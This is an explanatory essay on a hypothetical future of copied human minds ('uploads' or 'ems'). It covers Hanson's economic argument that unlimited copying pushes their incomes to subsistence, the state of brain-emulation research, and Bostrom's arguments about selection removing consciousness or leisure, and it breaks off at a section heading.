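# Digital populations descended from uploads and living at subsistence: their moral status, their welfare and the value of such a future

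## The scenario and the terms needed to judge it

An upload is a mind that runs on a computer by reproducing how one particular human brain works. It is also called a whole brain emulation or, in the economist Robin Hanson's term, an "em". Nobody has made one, but since the late 1980s a small group of roboticists, economists and philosophers has asked what would follow if somebody did. Some of them expect that uploads would multiply until each copy earned only enough to keep running. The open disputes are whether such minds would matter morally, how their lives would go, and whether a future full of them would be good.

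*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) explains the economics using the case of a contract lawyer. Suppose a company scans her brain and runs the result as software, which has her memories and drafts contracts as she does. An investor then offers to lend the price of a second computer so that a copy of her can also work. The original keeps her job, spouse and paintings. The copy gets none of these, but it needs no upbringing or law school and can bill clients from its first day. If its fees more than cover the loan and electricity, it makes sense to add a third copy, and then a fourth. Suppose this continues until there are a million copies, with fees falling as the supply of lawyers grows, until each copy earns only enough to pay for its hardware and power. No copy can then afford a holiday unless the rest improves its work enough to cover the expense. All the copies remember the same childhood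 and the same walk to the scanner.

### How a brain becomes a program

In Hanson's procedure, neuroscientists would first learn how a synapse, a cell or a cluster of cells changes its state in response to its neighbours. Technicians would then take one brain apart, record every unit, its present state and its connections, and have a computer update all the units together. If the model of each unit is good enough, the whole should respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain, even if it misses some detail. Nobody has to know how the brain reasons. Hanson compared this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who understands the language can do without understanding what the code does.

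Hanson gave two reasons to expect that good enough models of the units exist. Ordinary physics is finite and local, so a unit depends on a limited amount of nearby information. Brain states are also stable against small disturbances, so small errors in the model should not greatly change how the whole brain behaves. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that non-local effects of quantum gravity play a part in the brain, which would undercut the first reason, but Hanson thought this extremely unlikely. He granted that the models may be hard to find and that slightly wrong ones could have nasty results. He thought a brain model that got the hormonal regulation of emotion wrong would probably go mad or attempt suicide, as would a good one with no senses and no means of acting.

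*After Life* (Moravec, 1989) had earlier described a gentler route. The patient stays awake while a robot surgeon scans the top layer of her brain, writes a program that models it and compares the program's signals with those of the living tissue. She holds a button that switches between the two. Once she notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and goes on to the next layer, until the skull is empty. This surgeon has a comprehensive understanding of human neural architecture, far more than Hanson's route requires. Hanson needed a route that required less understanding because he assumed that people would learn to copy minds before they learned to design them. That ordering was a guess, and the economic half of the scenario depends on it, because if artificial intelligence does the lawyer's work more cheaply first, investors have less reason to lend money for copies of her.

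Researchers today split brain emulation into three tasks, which Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) list in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* as recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its structure, and running the resulting model in a real or virtual body. Mapping destroys the brain, because technicians fix it chemically, cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick and photograph these under an electron microscope. Recording therefore has to come first, and it is needed because a wiring map does not show how strongly each connection acts.

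Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. A program trained on all the contracts our lawyer ever drafted would also be a simulation of her, and it could replace her at work without being an upload.

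The fruit fly shows how much a wiring map can do alone. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map of a female fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, into a running model. They gave every neuron the same simple rule: add up the incoming current, let some of it leak away, fire at a threshold, then reset. The number of synapses between two cells set the strength of their link, and a single constant, tuned by trial and error, scaled all the links. When they switched on the cells that sense sugar, activity spread through the network to a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as a fly does when it touches something sweet. In live flies, experimenters then activated the cells that the model had picked out. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (Троицкий вариант — Наука, 2026) reports that some of the predictions held and some failed.

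This is Hanson's porting argument on a small scale, and it partly works. Feeding behaviour emerged from the wiring with almost no theory of how a fly decides to eat. But Mineault (2026) points out in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that the map omits the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each cell. He adds that fly brains are much alike and that their wiring drives most of what they do, whereas in the mammalian cortex learning accounts for a good deal. A scan that captured the lawyer's wiring but missed what learning had done to her synapses would probably lose her knowledge of contract law, which is what made her worth copying.

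So claims of success need care. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a virtual body, and its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* notes that the brain model came from Shiu's work and that only the link to the body was new. Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), calls the result a work in progress and a first step. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, responded by calling for agreed definitions and tests. In September Mineault concluded that "we have not uploaded flies".

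The largest map of a whole brain to date covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, and MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026) puts the human labour behind it at 44 years. Recording neural activity lags behind mapping. When Zanichelli and colleagues wrote, nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once at single-cell resolution. In humans, the largest volume that anyone had mapped down to the synapse was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, with 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells fully checked. Recent work on larval zebrafish cost around $100 per neuron, and at that price mapping a human brain's 86 billion neurons would cost $8.6 trillion. The short companion to the report, *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead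 of hardware and algorithms. It describes models of animals with under a million neurons as possible within the decade, and puts an international project for the human brain a decade or more away, at a cost above $10 billion. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists contributed to the report, expects human emulation in "a few decades". The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on five years of data that scientists have yet to collect, and reports doubts about its feasibility. This evidence doesn't rule out uploads, but it gives no reason to expect the lawyer's scan soon.

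### Clans, income and welfare

All the copies that come from one original person make up a copy clan, so the million lawyers are one clan. "Descendant" is a broader term for any mind that comes from an upload by copying, ageing, editing or the recombination of parts. Moravec expected the editing to begin early. A mind running a thousand times faster would have several minutes to think while a cup fell off a table, and he thought one of the first changes it made to itself would be to delay boredom. Later it would swap memories and skills with other people's minds. After enough of these exchanges, a descendant might have little in common with any human who ever lived.

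Subsistence income is the lowest income on which a mind can pay for its own running and stay productive. Hanson sets this level at the point where any further cut in living standards would reduce a worker's output, and so her wage, by more than the cut saved. If an hour of rest or a pleasant virtual office improves a lawyer's drafting by more than it costs, that expense counts as part of subsistence. The lowest income at which she is willing to make copies of herself may be well above what those copies would need to keep going. A population is in what economists call a Malthusian equilibrium when it has grown until average income has fallen to about subsistence.

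Welfare is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers have three main theories of welfare. Hedonism holds that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than suffering. The preference-satisfaction theory holds that a life goes well to the extent that the person living it gets what they want. Objective-list theories hold that certain things, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, make a life better whether or not the person enjoys or wants them. A copy that loves contracts, feels no pain and has no friends might have a very good life according to the first two theories and a bad one according to the third.

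The zero line is the level of welfare at which a life is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it, and a life above it is worth living. Subsistence income may leave some minds above that line and others below it. Hanson assumed that the lawyer would agree to a copy if she decided that the copy would find its life "worth living", meaning better to have existed than not. She has to make that forecast on the day of copying. She knows the copy's mind better than any parent knows a future child's, but she still has to guess what its life will be like after it has worked on contracts for a subjective century.

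Something has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons to consider its interests. A cathedral may deserve protection without having moral status, because the protection is for the sake of the people who value it. Whether uploads would have moral status depends heavily on whether they would feel anything. Hanson left that question open. He said only that uploads must act as if they feel, and that many people would therefore believe they do.

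The million lawyers could be called poor in several senses, and one may be true of them without the others. One sense is having few resources, though an upload may need very little. Hanson calculated that, with molecular-scale computers that nobody has yet built, the brain of an upload in a body seven millimetres tall could run about 260 times faster than ours on 16 watts. At that rate, a year of the upload's experience would take about 34 hours and half a kilowatt-hour of electricity, while a human brain, at about 20 watts, uses some 175 kilowatt-hours in a year.

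Poverty can also mean having a low income relative to others. The copies have similar incomes to one another but far lower incomes than the investors who lent them their hardware. Hanson noted that a tax on uploads to compensate the humans they displace would, counted per copy, take from the poor to pay the relatively rich. Counted per clan, the tax might not fall on the poor, because a million tiny incomes can add up to a fortune. Either way, relative income affects power, including the power to set the terms on which copies run.

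Neither condition settles whether the copies have low welfare. Hanson wrote that a fall in wealth per copy "would not be a bad thing from their point of view", because the choice to copy shows a preference for many poorer selves over one richer self, much as parents accept the expense of children. This is a reasonable argument about preferences, but it does not show that the poorer selves live above the zero line. A hedonist would want to know how the copies feel from day to day before agreeing.

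### Where the idea comes from

Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wanted to keep people from falling behind machines. He treated copies as insurance against death and a way to have several adventures at once, and said little about wages. In a 1994 article, Hanson considered the labour market and made a Darwinian argument that if copying is fast and cheap, the minds most willing and able to multiply soon make up most of the population. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered whether competition might favour minds that lack consciousness or the activities humans value for their own sake. He called agents that keep both "eudaemonic", and asked whether their survival would require a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. In his 2016 book, Hanson described the upload economy in detail, including its cities and working hours, and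 argued that most of its inhabitants would think their lives good. Carl Shulman and Bostrom later examined what humans would owe to digital minds, some of which might be "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more welfare than humans from the same resources.

Would free copying push incomes down to subsistence, and whose copies would be left? If the lawyer's copies can feel, do a million nearly identical ones count a million times as much as she does, and how much does a copy that runs for one afternoon count? Would their lives be above the zero line, and would selection keep them there or remove whatever made them pleasant? If each life is only just worth living, could enough of them make the future better than one with far fewer people who live very well? The same matter and energy could support other kinds of minds, or fewer and richer uploads. If people decided they wanted one of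 those futures instead, it is unclear who could limit the copying, or what would have to be given up to do it.

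## Why free copying would push incomes down to subsistence

The argument that incomes would fall starts with one upload deciding whether to allow one copy of herself. In Hanson's 1994 article, she is a lawyer who doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her, and someone else offers to pay for the copying. She agrees if the copy's life would be worth living, so the argument doesn't require her to want descendants. Hanson supposes that the copy's life would be worth living if its wages, plus interest on whatever money it starts with, cover some minimum standard of living.

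### From one loan to a market wage

If wages are high enough, a copy can start out in debt. Suppose contract lawyers earn 100,000 a year, and running a copy costs 1,000 a year, including the payments on its hardware. Suppose also that a lawyer won't agree to a copy that would earn less than 5,000 a year. A copy made today would earn twenty times that minimum, so a lender could charge a lot for the hardware and she would still agree.

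Her feelings about copies move that minimum up or down, since she may like the company and dislike the competition for work. Either way, she keeps making copies while expected income is above some threshold and stops when it falls below. Hanson granted that most uploads might reject this way of thinking. But those who accept it keep copying until pay falls to their threshold, and clients then have no reason to pay anyone else more. A few willing uploads are therefore enough to set the wage for the whole trade, as long as there are too many of them to conspire to keep pay up. The trade ends up with more contract lawyers than before, but many of the previous ones lose their work, and a large fraction of the new ones are copies of one person.

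"Wage" here means pay per contract, not per hour. The upload who drafts contracts for the least money wins the work, and she may work fast enough to earn a decent income.

Wages are only a little safer in a trade that no upload has learned. If pay in that trade exceeds an upload's minimum by more than the cost of learning it, a lender can fund a copy's training and then fund copies of the trained copy. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Hanson's later book, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines Google filling a thousand programming jobs with copies of one very good, very hard-working programmer. Her talent then stops earning a premium because it is no longer rare. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan reproduced on the website Econlib, Hanson writes that employers now hire fewer lawyers than they would like because lawyers cost more than janitors. If uploads of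 both cost about the same to run, employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) estimated that about a thousand people would have to agree to a scan for competition to push wages down close to subsistence. With that many scans competing for jobs, and a thousand useful adjustments to their minds, he expected almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware and its utilities.

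### The values limit and the subsistence limit

Hanson's 1994 article describes two limits at which copying could stop. At the values limit, almost no capable and versatile upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage. At the subsistence limit, wages have fallen to subsistence income, below which uploads can't make ends meet.

The invented figures show how far apart these can be. Let N0 be the number of contract lawyers before copying begins and N the number at some later time, and suppose that pay follows

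w = 100,000 × (N/N0)^(-1/2)

Under this rule, four times as many lawyers earn half as much each. If the lawyer and everyone like her refuse to work for less than 5,000, copying stops at the values limit, with 400 times as many lawyers as at the start. If some upload will work for bare running costs, copying continues until pay falls to 1,000, at N = 10,000 N0. Each lawyer then earns a hundredth of the original pay, but the total wage bill is 100 times larger because there are 10,000 times as many lawyers.

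That rise in the total wage bill depends on the demand curve. With an exponent of -1 instead of -1/2, copying would stop at 100 times the original number and the wage bill would not change. With a steeper curve, the bill would shrink. Pay per copy ends at 1,000 in every case, even if demand for contracts grows. If clients will pay twice as much for any given number of lawyers, the population rises to 40,000 N0 and pay per copy returns to 1,000, as in the Malthusian equilibrium.

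Hanson accepted that with today's values, copying would stop before pay fell to subsistence, because few people who would make productive uploads would work for so little. He expected those values to change because copying would favour whoever accepts the lowest pay. Without that change, his argument supports a large fall in pay but not a fall to subsistence.

### Why growth would not outrun copying

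Caplan, who disagrees with much of Hanson's book, called the Malthusian model a "colossal failure" for biological humans but thought it would work for minds that people can copy like software. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already explained why the two cases differ. Average income rises only while output grows faster than population. It has risen over the past two centuries because humans reproduce slowly and most of them don't want as many children as they could support.

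Neither brake works well on uploads. A human couple can have about one child a year, and the child takes about fifteen years to mature. A copy is an adult immediately, and Bostrom thought an upload population might double in days or less. In the lawyer example, growing from N0 to 10,000 N0 takes a little over thirteen doublings, which is about forty days if each doubling takes three days and factories can supply the hardware.

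People's preferences might also limit copying. In a comment on one of Caplan's Econlib posts (2016), Bill Woolsey argued that sexual desire drove population growth in the old Malthusian world, and that birth control has since broken the link between the two. Uploads don't make copies as a by-product of some pleasure, so it isn't obvious why anyone would want as many as possible. But Hanson's scenario doesn't require anyone to want that. A lender who can collect 1,500 a year from a copy that costs 1,000 to run has a motive to fund one more, and so does the next lender, until the profit disappears.

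Woolsey also asked what all these workers would produce, and for whom. Hanson replied, under another of Caplan's posts on Econlib, that a subsistence economy mostly produces what its members need to subsist, which for uploads means computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication. This is coherent, though it makes the population's size depend on owners reinvesting their returns in hardware. If the owners spent the money on themselves, there would probably be fewer uploads, but competition would still hold each one's pay near its costs.

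In the long run, physics prevents output from growing as fast as the population could. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation expanding in all directions at the speed of light gains resources only polynomially, at a rate proportional to about the square of the time elapsed, while unconstrained copying is exponential. The rate follows the square because new material comes in at the surface of an expanding sphere, and the area of that surface grows with the square of the radius. The total inside grows with the cube. If the sphere holds one unit of resources after a year, and a population starts at one and doubles every year, there are about a thousand of each after ten years. After a hundred years, a million units of resources would have to support around 10^30 minds, which is impossible, so copying would have slowed long before. A longer doubling time only delays the point at which population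 overtakes resources.

This argument gives no date, and a population could stay well ahead of its costs for a long time before the geometry mattered. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what standard growth theory implies in the meantime. Investors in his model can buy ordinary computers or pay for machine minds, which include uploads. If one investment paid better they would switch to it, so in equilibrium both pay the same. A machine mind's wage therefore equals the yearly cost of owning a computer:

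wage = (I + d) × P

Here P is the price of the computer, I is the interest rate, and d is the yearly rate at which the price falls. Investors have to recover this loss in value. If I and d stay constant, wages fall at the same rate as computer prices.

Hanson modeled growth using numbers he considered conservative, including computer prices that halve every two years. In this model, annual output growth rises from 4.3 percent to 45 percent. But the population of machine minds grows faster, at about 80 percent a year, so output per mind halves every two years. Pay falls because investors can add workers as freely as they add machines, not because any resource has run out.

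### What a fixed factor adds

One might still hope that better tools and technology will keep raising what each worker can produce. Matthew Barnett explains why this may fail in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). His subject is human wages after artificial general intelligence, or AGI, by which he means technology that can replace human workers in every task. The mathematics carries over to copied minds. Output Y depends on technology A, labour L, capital K and land W:

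Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, with a + b + c = 1

"Land" stands for anything essential that investment can't increase, which may include energy. The wage is the extra output from one more worker. Duplicating the whole Earth, including its land, would double output and leave wages unchanged. But if labour and capital both grow s-fold on the same land, the wage is multiplied by s^(-c), so it falls.

How fast the wage falls depends on c, and the lawyer example uses a high value, which makes the wage fall quickly. If capital grows in step with the lawyers, the exponent of -1/2 corresponds to c = 1/2. With c = 0.1, a 100-fold fall in the wage would take 10^20 times as many workers. Land would matter sooner if other inputs were poorer substitutes for it than this formula assumes, but a fixed factor could easily have little effect on wages for a long time. Barnett thinks that innovation may raise wages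 for many years after AGI arrives. He expects them to fall later because technology has limits too. Productivity growth of 1 percent a year, continued for 30,000 years, would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below human subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The theory doesn't give a firmer answer. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that wages may rise or fall under full automation, depending on returns to scale, the importance of natural resources and the direction of technical change.

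That uncertainty matters more for humans than for uploads. Rising productivity can help a human worker for a long time if nothing else can do her job, because nobody can quickly make more workers like her. It helps an upload only until lenders have paid for more copies. An upload's standard of living depends on the gap between its pay and its running costs, and free copying closes that gap whether pay in general is rising or falling.

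### Clans that restrict their own numbers

All of this assumes that copies compete. In the passage Caplan reproduced, Hanson explicitly assumes that there are enough willing uploads and that they have not organised to avoid competing with each other. The second assumption looks doubtful at first, because members of a clan share a past and many interests. Hanson had also suggested in 1994 that some clans would decide centrally how many copies to make.

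Suppose one clan has a monopoly on contract law and makes as many copies as will maximize its profit after running costs. With the demand curve above, it stops at 2,500 N0, where each copy earns 2,000. That is twice the running cost, but still 98 percent below what lawyers earned before copying began. A monopoly would keep income per copy higher in a trade where demand responded less to price.

Once a second clan can do the work, the first can charge only a little more than its rival's costs. In *Boost For Being Best*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson tried to estimate how much more. He judged from the spread of wages today that the best person in the world at a task is a little over 3 percent more productive than the second best. If uploads are most productive on a 70-hour week, the best clan could take about 20 extra minutes of leisure a day even under the strongest competition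 from other clans. He considered this an underestimate. A reader of the blog objected that the surplus would belong to the clan, which might not spend it on leisure, and Hanson agreed that it isn't obvious how clans would spend it.

Another reader there doubted that a surplus could exist. He argued that if every free block of computing time went to the highest bidder, a copy facing deletion would bid everything it could earn, so pay would fall to the cost of the hardware and stay there. Hanson answered that clans pay for training and marketing and recover the money by taking a share of each copy's wages. He said each copy therefore signs a contract not to take jobs that pay too little to cover that share, and clans without such contracts go bankrupt. The reader replied that someone would have to enforce these contracts, and that a single defector who undercut the clan could found a new clan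 of cheaper copies.

I think both have part of the answer, and an example helps to separate the parts.

Suppose training a lawyer costs 1,000,000 and the clan recovers it from 10,000 copies in a year. Each copy must then earn 100 on top of its running costs of 1,000. A defector who already has the training can undercut the clan by that 100, and if this happened often, nobody would pay to train the next lawyer. So Hanson is right that trades that need costly training will survive only where somebody enforces the contracts. But the extra 100 repays the training, so the copy has no more to spend on itself.

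Copies might find it easier than people do to enforce a wage agreement. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes evolutionary pressures that favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could probably hold its members to an agreed wage, but it could not stop another group from charging less.

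Estimates of the remaining margin vary. In the review *The Age of Em* (2016), Bayesian Investor asks whether Hanson means wages 50 percent above subsistence or 1 percent, and takes him to be hinting at 50. An unsigned reply on the same page suggests 10 percent is typical. For a copy that needs 1,000 a year, margins of 1, 10 and 50 percent come to 10, 100 and 500. Any of these might matter to the copy, but none is close to the lawyer's old salary.

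### Income from capital

Even if wages fell to subsistence, people could still have other income. Hanson noted in 1994 that an upload who refused to copy could live on investments more or less for ever, and that ordinary humans could stop working and still get richer if they owned shares in the firms that lend to uploads. The gains from a larger economy would go largely to the owners of what the copies need.

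Capital helps the copies much less. If the lawyer has 1,000,000 invested at 5 percent, she receives 50,000 a year. Split equally among 10,000 copies, that is 5 a year each. She can keep the whole fortune by not copying herself, but then she is a tiny part of the population, so the average upload stays poor even if some are very rich.

Caplan reported on Econlib that he and Hanson had come close to agreeing that wages would fall to subsistence for both humans and machines, while humans would go on consuming far more than subsistence. According to *Superintelligence 18*, reading-group notes on Bostrom's book about machine intelligence, humans do well if they own some capital, keep others from taking it, and don't multiply too much themselves.

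Caplan doubted that humans could keep their property, because uploads in Hanson's scenario live through millennia in one human year. He calculated that if each generation of uploads had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing it, the chance would be around 40 percent per human year. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

### Barriers to entry and rival minds

Hanson expected early uploads to learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, which is slow when the colleagues are human. He thought a large family of copies might lack the variety of thought that creative trades need. He also expected a head start to be a large advantage, so that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job. These barriers affect who gets copied and how soon, but they would keep pay up only if the uploads already in a trade stopped competing with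 one another.

Caplan's strongest economic objection is that growth would be much slower than Hanson expects. Hanson's book assumes an economy that doubles every month, and Caplan listed obstacles to this, including zoning, regulation, natural resources and location. He said he would be amazed if uploads even doubled the world's growth rate. Hanson replied that one could have said the same before farming or industry, and that people eventually overcame those obstacles. Caplan's doubts about monthly doubling are reasonable, but slow growth would not protect wages. If permits hold up factories and railways while computers remain easy to build, each new copy has less to work with and pay falls sooner. If computers themselves are scarce, there will be fewer copies, but the owners of the computers can charge more for running them, so the copies still keep little. A legal limit on copying, unlike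 slow growth, could keep wages above subsistence.

The most serious threat to the scenario is that AI cheaper than uploads will be developed first. Hanson argued for a long upload era partly because AI researchers he asked informally said they had seen 5 to 10 percent of the necessary progress in their fields in twenty years. According to Alexander, he concluded that human-level AI was probably at least 400 years away. Alexander objected that published surveys of researchers gave less than 50 years, and that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology, since they built cars without imitating muscle and aeroplanes that don't flap their wings. Progress in AI since 2016 has made the 400-year figure very hard to defend.

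If AI can draft contracts for 200 a year, clients will pay about 200, and no lender will fund a copy of the lawyer that costs 1,000 to run. There would then be no vast population of working uploads. The uploads who already existed would be in the position Barnett describes for humans in his article for Epoch AI. They might still find work if they had a comparative advantage in some task, meaning that they give up less than others do by performing it. But their wages might not cover the cost of staying alive. In that case, uploads without savings or somebody willing to support them would have to run more slowly or stop.

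## Which minds selection would favour

Competition over pay also determines which minds make up the population. Among uploaded lawyers, for example, those who will work for the least end up with the most copies. Nobody has to intend this, because natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, offspring resemble their parents, and the differences affect how many offspring each individual leaves.

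### How uploads meet the conditions for selection

Biological humans meet these conditions too, but selection acts on them slowly. Bostrom points out that anyone who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate sperm or eggs at every opportunity, and hardly anyone does. Human desires evolved in a world where acting on them reliably led to children, which it no longer does. If technology and society stopped changing, he would expect people to evolve a direct wish for descendants, or an aversion to birth control. Some of the necessary variation already exists. The Hutterites, a religious group in North America, have averaged nine children per family for a century. But it would take many generations for such people to dominate, and the world is currently changing faster than that.

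Selection would act on uploads with little delay. Money buys the hardware that runs copies, so any trait that raises a mind's earnings, or its willingness to be copied, would soon raise its numbers. Inheritance is also more exact, since a copy starts with all of the original's values, whereas the daughter of frugal parents may learn from her friends to spend freely. Hanson argued that ideas picked up from other people would therefore interfere less with selection.

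Bostrom thinks variation would arise among uploads even if copying were exact. He accepts that an upload could check every copy against the original before running it, and that error-correcting codes could make copying mistakes negligibly rare. But the people who were scanned differ from the start, and he thinks it safe to assume that some people alive today would gladly make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to make more. Copies also change as they learn and age, and new ideas spread among them. If uploads add new abilities or exchange parts of their minds, the combinations may behave in ways that nobody predicted. Preventing all of this would require banning experiment and reorganisation altogether, which he thinks would be bad in itself.

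Hanson expected members of a large clan to make themselves different on purpose. He said identical twins differ more if they grow up together than if they grow up apart, and supposed that a copy with a million siblings would try even harder to be different. Investors could add to the variation and speed up the selection. Biological evolution depends on useful accidents, whereas a lender can look for the few capable people whose values are most extreme or easiest to change, since they are the most likely to repay. Somebody could also start the same saved mind many times, give each copy a different drug or training, and keep whichever worked best. Hanson didn't recommend such experiments, but he thought someone would do them if they worked.

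### The values of a lasting lineage

Hanson thought the minds that most want copies of themselves would do well only for a while. A clan that copies itself because it enjoys being numerous will make copies that can't earn enough to support themselves, and will eventually run out of money, while a clan that is reluctant to copy itself leaves profitable work to others. Over many generations, he expected selection to favour lineages that spend their money on whatever most increases their long-term wealth, whether that is a copy, training or an afternoon off, because wealth pays for further copies.

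Hanson expected uploads to keep rest that pays for itself and stop spending on "frills" that don't, so he didn't expect them to become as poor as possible. He thought the desire for children would be the hardest value to change because it is so deeply ingrained. But children would rarely repay the cost of raising them when an adult copy can start work at once.

Selection would also change attitudes to death. Suppose the lawyer can set a copy to work on a speculative case. The copy costs 1,000 to run, and the case has a one in ten chance of bringing in 20,000. If it fails, the money runs out and the copy loses its hardware. Ten attempts cost 10,000, so on average the clan doubles its money. The lawyer will probably refuse if she thinks of each failure as a death, but if she compares it, as Hanson does, to forgetting a party because she was too drunk, she will accept and her clan will grow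 faster.

This attitude is routine in Hanson's later book. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* describes his "spurs", copies that uploads make for one chore and that may exist for only a couple of subjective hours. The reviewer in Computational Complexity's *Robin Hanson's Ems* (2016) doubted that minds copied from humans would want lives this short. Someone, apparently Hanson, replied there that a culture can press its members to find ways to be content with what it needs. Selection strengthens this reply, because the culture wouldn't have to persuade everyone, and those it failed to persuade would make fewer copies.

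Selection would favour lineages that gamble freely with single copies but carefully with the clan's fortune. Suppose a gamble has even odds of multiplying a fortune by 1.6 or cutting it in half. The average result is a gain of 5 percent. But a clan that repeatedly stakes everything on it will typically win about half the time, and one win and one loss together leave it with 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 of what it had, so it shrinks by a fifth every two rounds. A clan that spreads its money over many independent gambles of this kind gets close to the average and grows. Hanson reached a similar conclusion in a footnote, saying that selection should favour something close to indifference to risk over the long term, which implies valuing the results of short, independent periods roughly by their logarithm.

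### How fast a small advantage spreads

Suppose type A grows by 10 percent per round of copying and type B by 8 percent, perhaps because B spends a little on holidays that don't pay for themselves. A starts as 0.1 percent of the population. After n rounds, the ratio of A to B is

A/B = (0.001/0.999) × (1.10/1.08)^n

A starts at 0.1 percent of the population, and each round raises the ratio of A to B by about 1.85 percent. After 100 rounds A is still only about 0.6 percent of the population, and an observer might not notice it. The two types are equal after about 376 rounds, and after about 753 rounds A makes up 99.9 percent.

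The number of rounds is roughly 13.8 divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the growth factors, so a smaller advantage takes proportionally longer. In the post *Ems evolve*, Bayesian Investor considers the cost of storing whatever instructions make a mind value fun. It would be a tiny part of the cost of running an intelligent mind, but he warns that tiny disadvantages can matter over enough cycles of reproduction. If the cost lowered B's growth factor by one part in a million, the reversal would take nearly 14 million rounds. That is a long time even for uploads, though perhaps not for a population spreading across galaxies.

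### Bostrom's two scenarios

Nothing so far implies that the winners would be unpleasant or empty. They could be cheerful and thrifty. Bostrom described two ways in which selection might instead remove what humans care about, though he didn't claim that either would happen. He was arguing against the belief that evolution can be trusted to keep producing better things because it produced humans. Even if intelligent life died out early on 99.9 percent of the planets where life began, observers would still see progress in their own planet's history, because only the successful planets would have observers.

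In his Mindless Outsourcers scenario, neuroscientists learn to separate an upload's abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. Our lawyer stops doing her own arithmetic because a specialised module does it more cheaply. Then she hires a language module to draft her clauses, and later an executive module that reads her goals and manages her affairs. Modules built to a common standard work together more easily, so competition favours standard parts, with other modules translating between the standards. An upload who keeps her own abilities may enjoy using them, as a hobbyist enjoys growing vegetables, but she is less efficient and falls behind.

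Selection might produce individual modules, huge colonies of them, or something as complex as a human mind but built quite differently. The resulting society could be rich and technologically advanced without anyone in it feeling anything, and Bostrom thinks its wealth would then benefit no one. He objected to machines replacing biological humans only if the machines lacked conscious experience.

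Alexander's Slate Star Codex review, drawing on the writer Nick Land, extends this argument from minds to firms. It describes a hypothetical battery company that replaces its workers, inventor and chief executive with software. Its shareholders become banks run by algorithms, and its customers become trucks that carry raw materials to other automated firms. Each change raises profits. By the end, the economy still grows as before, but nobody wants any of its products for their own sake.

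In Bostrom's other scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, the workers could be fully conscious, but their world would lack most of what makes life valuable. Humans enjoy humour, friendship, art, sport and philosophy because such tastes once helped their ancestors to survive and reproduce. In an upload economy, the most successful life might instead be constant, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

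Both scenarios would replace Bostrom's eudaemonic agents, such as a conscious lawyer who still paints on Sundays for its own sake.

### Whether play and art could survive as signals

Animals and people have many traits and habits that look useless, and some biologists explain them as signals that are hard to fake. A peacock's tail, for example, shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it. If dancing and wit are similarly reliable signals of intelligence or stamina, competition among digital minds might preserve them.

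Bostrom gave several reasons to doubt that the need to signal good qualities would preserve worthwhile activities such as dancing. Much display in nature serves to attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Uploads might also have easier ways to prove their qualities. Professional lenders already look at bank statements more than at expensive watches, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might confirm that a lawyer is honest and quick without watching her dance. Signals also don't have to be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed at potlatches by publicly destroying their own wealth, and the costly signals of future minds might be no better.

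But play may be more than a signal. Hanson pointed out in *Play Will Persist* that it is common among mammals, birds, fish and even some invertebrates, nearly all of which live close to subsistence. Young animals use an estimated 2 to 15 percent of their daily calories on play, and it distracts them from danger. The researcher Harcourt watched southern sea lions attack 102 seal pups and kill 26, of which 22 had been playing just beforehand. Play must bring large benefits to be so widespread despite these drawbacks. Hanson listed learning, finding new ways of doing things, building trust and settling status, all of which uploads would still need.

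Readers of Overcoming Bias raised two good objections. One was that play mainly educates the young, whereas copies arrive already trained. Hanson's post had partly answered this by noting that humans keep youthful traits, including play, throughout their lives. The other was that animals have spare time because extra hunting would bring them little, as with a tiger that has already eaten enough. An upload paid by the contract can sell every extra hour, so it always gives up income when it rests.

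These objections weaken some items on Hanson's list more than others. If auditors can inspect minds, uploads need games less to show loyalty or rank. Exploration is harder to replace, because nobody knows in advance what it will turn up. A clan of lawyers might drop karaoke but keep the idle arguments that occasionally produce a new kind of contract. Even Hanson was confident only about the early upload era, not the indefinite future.

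### Two senses of being outcompeted

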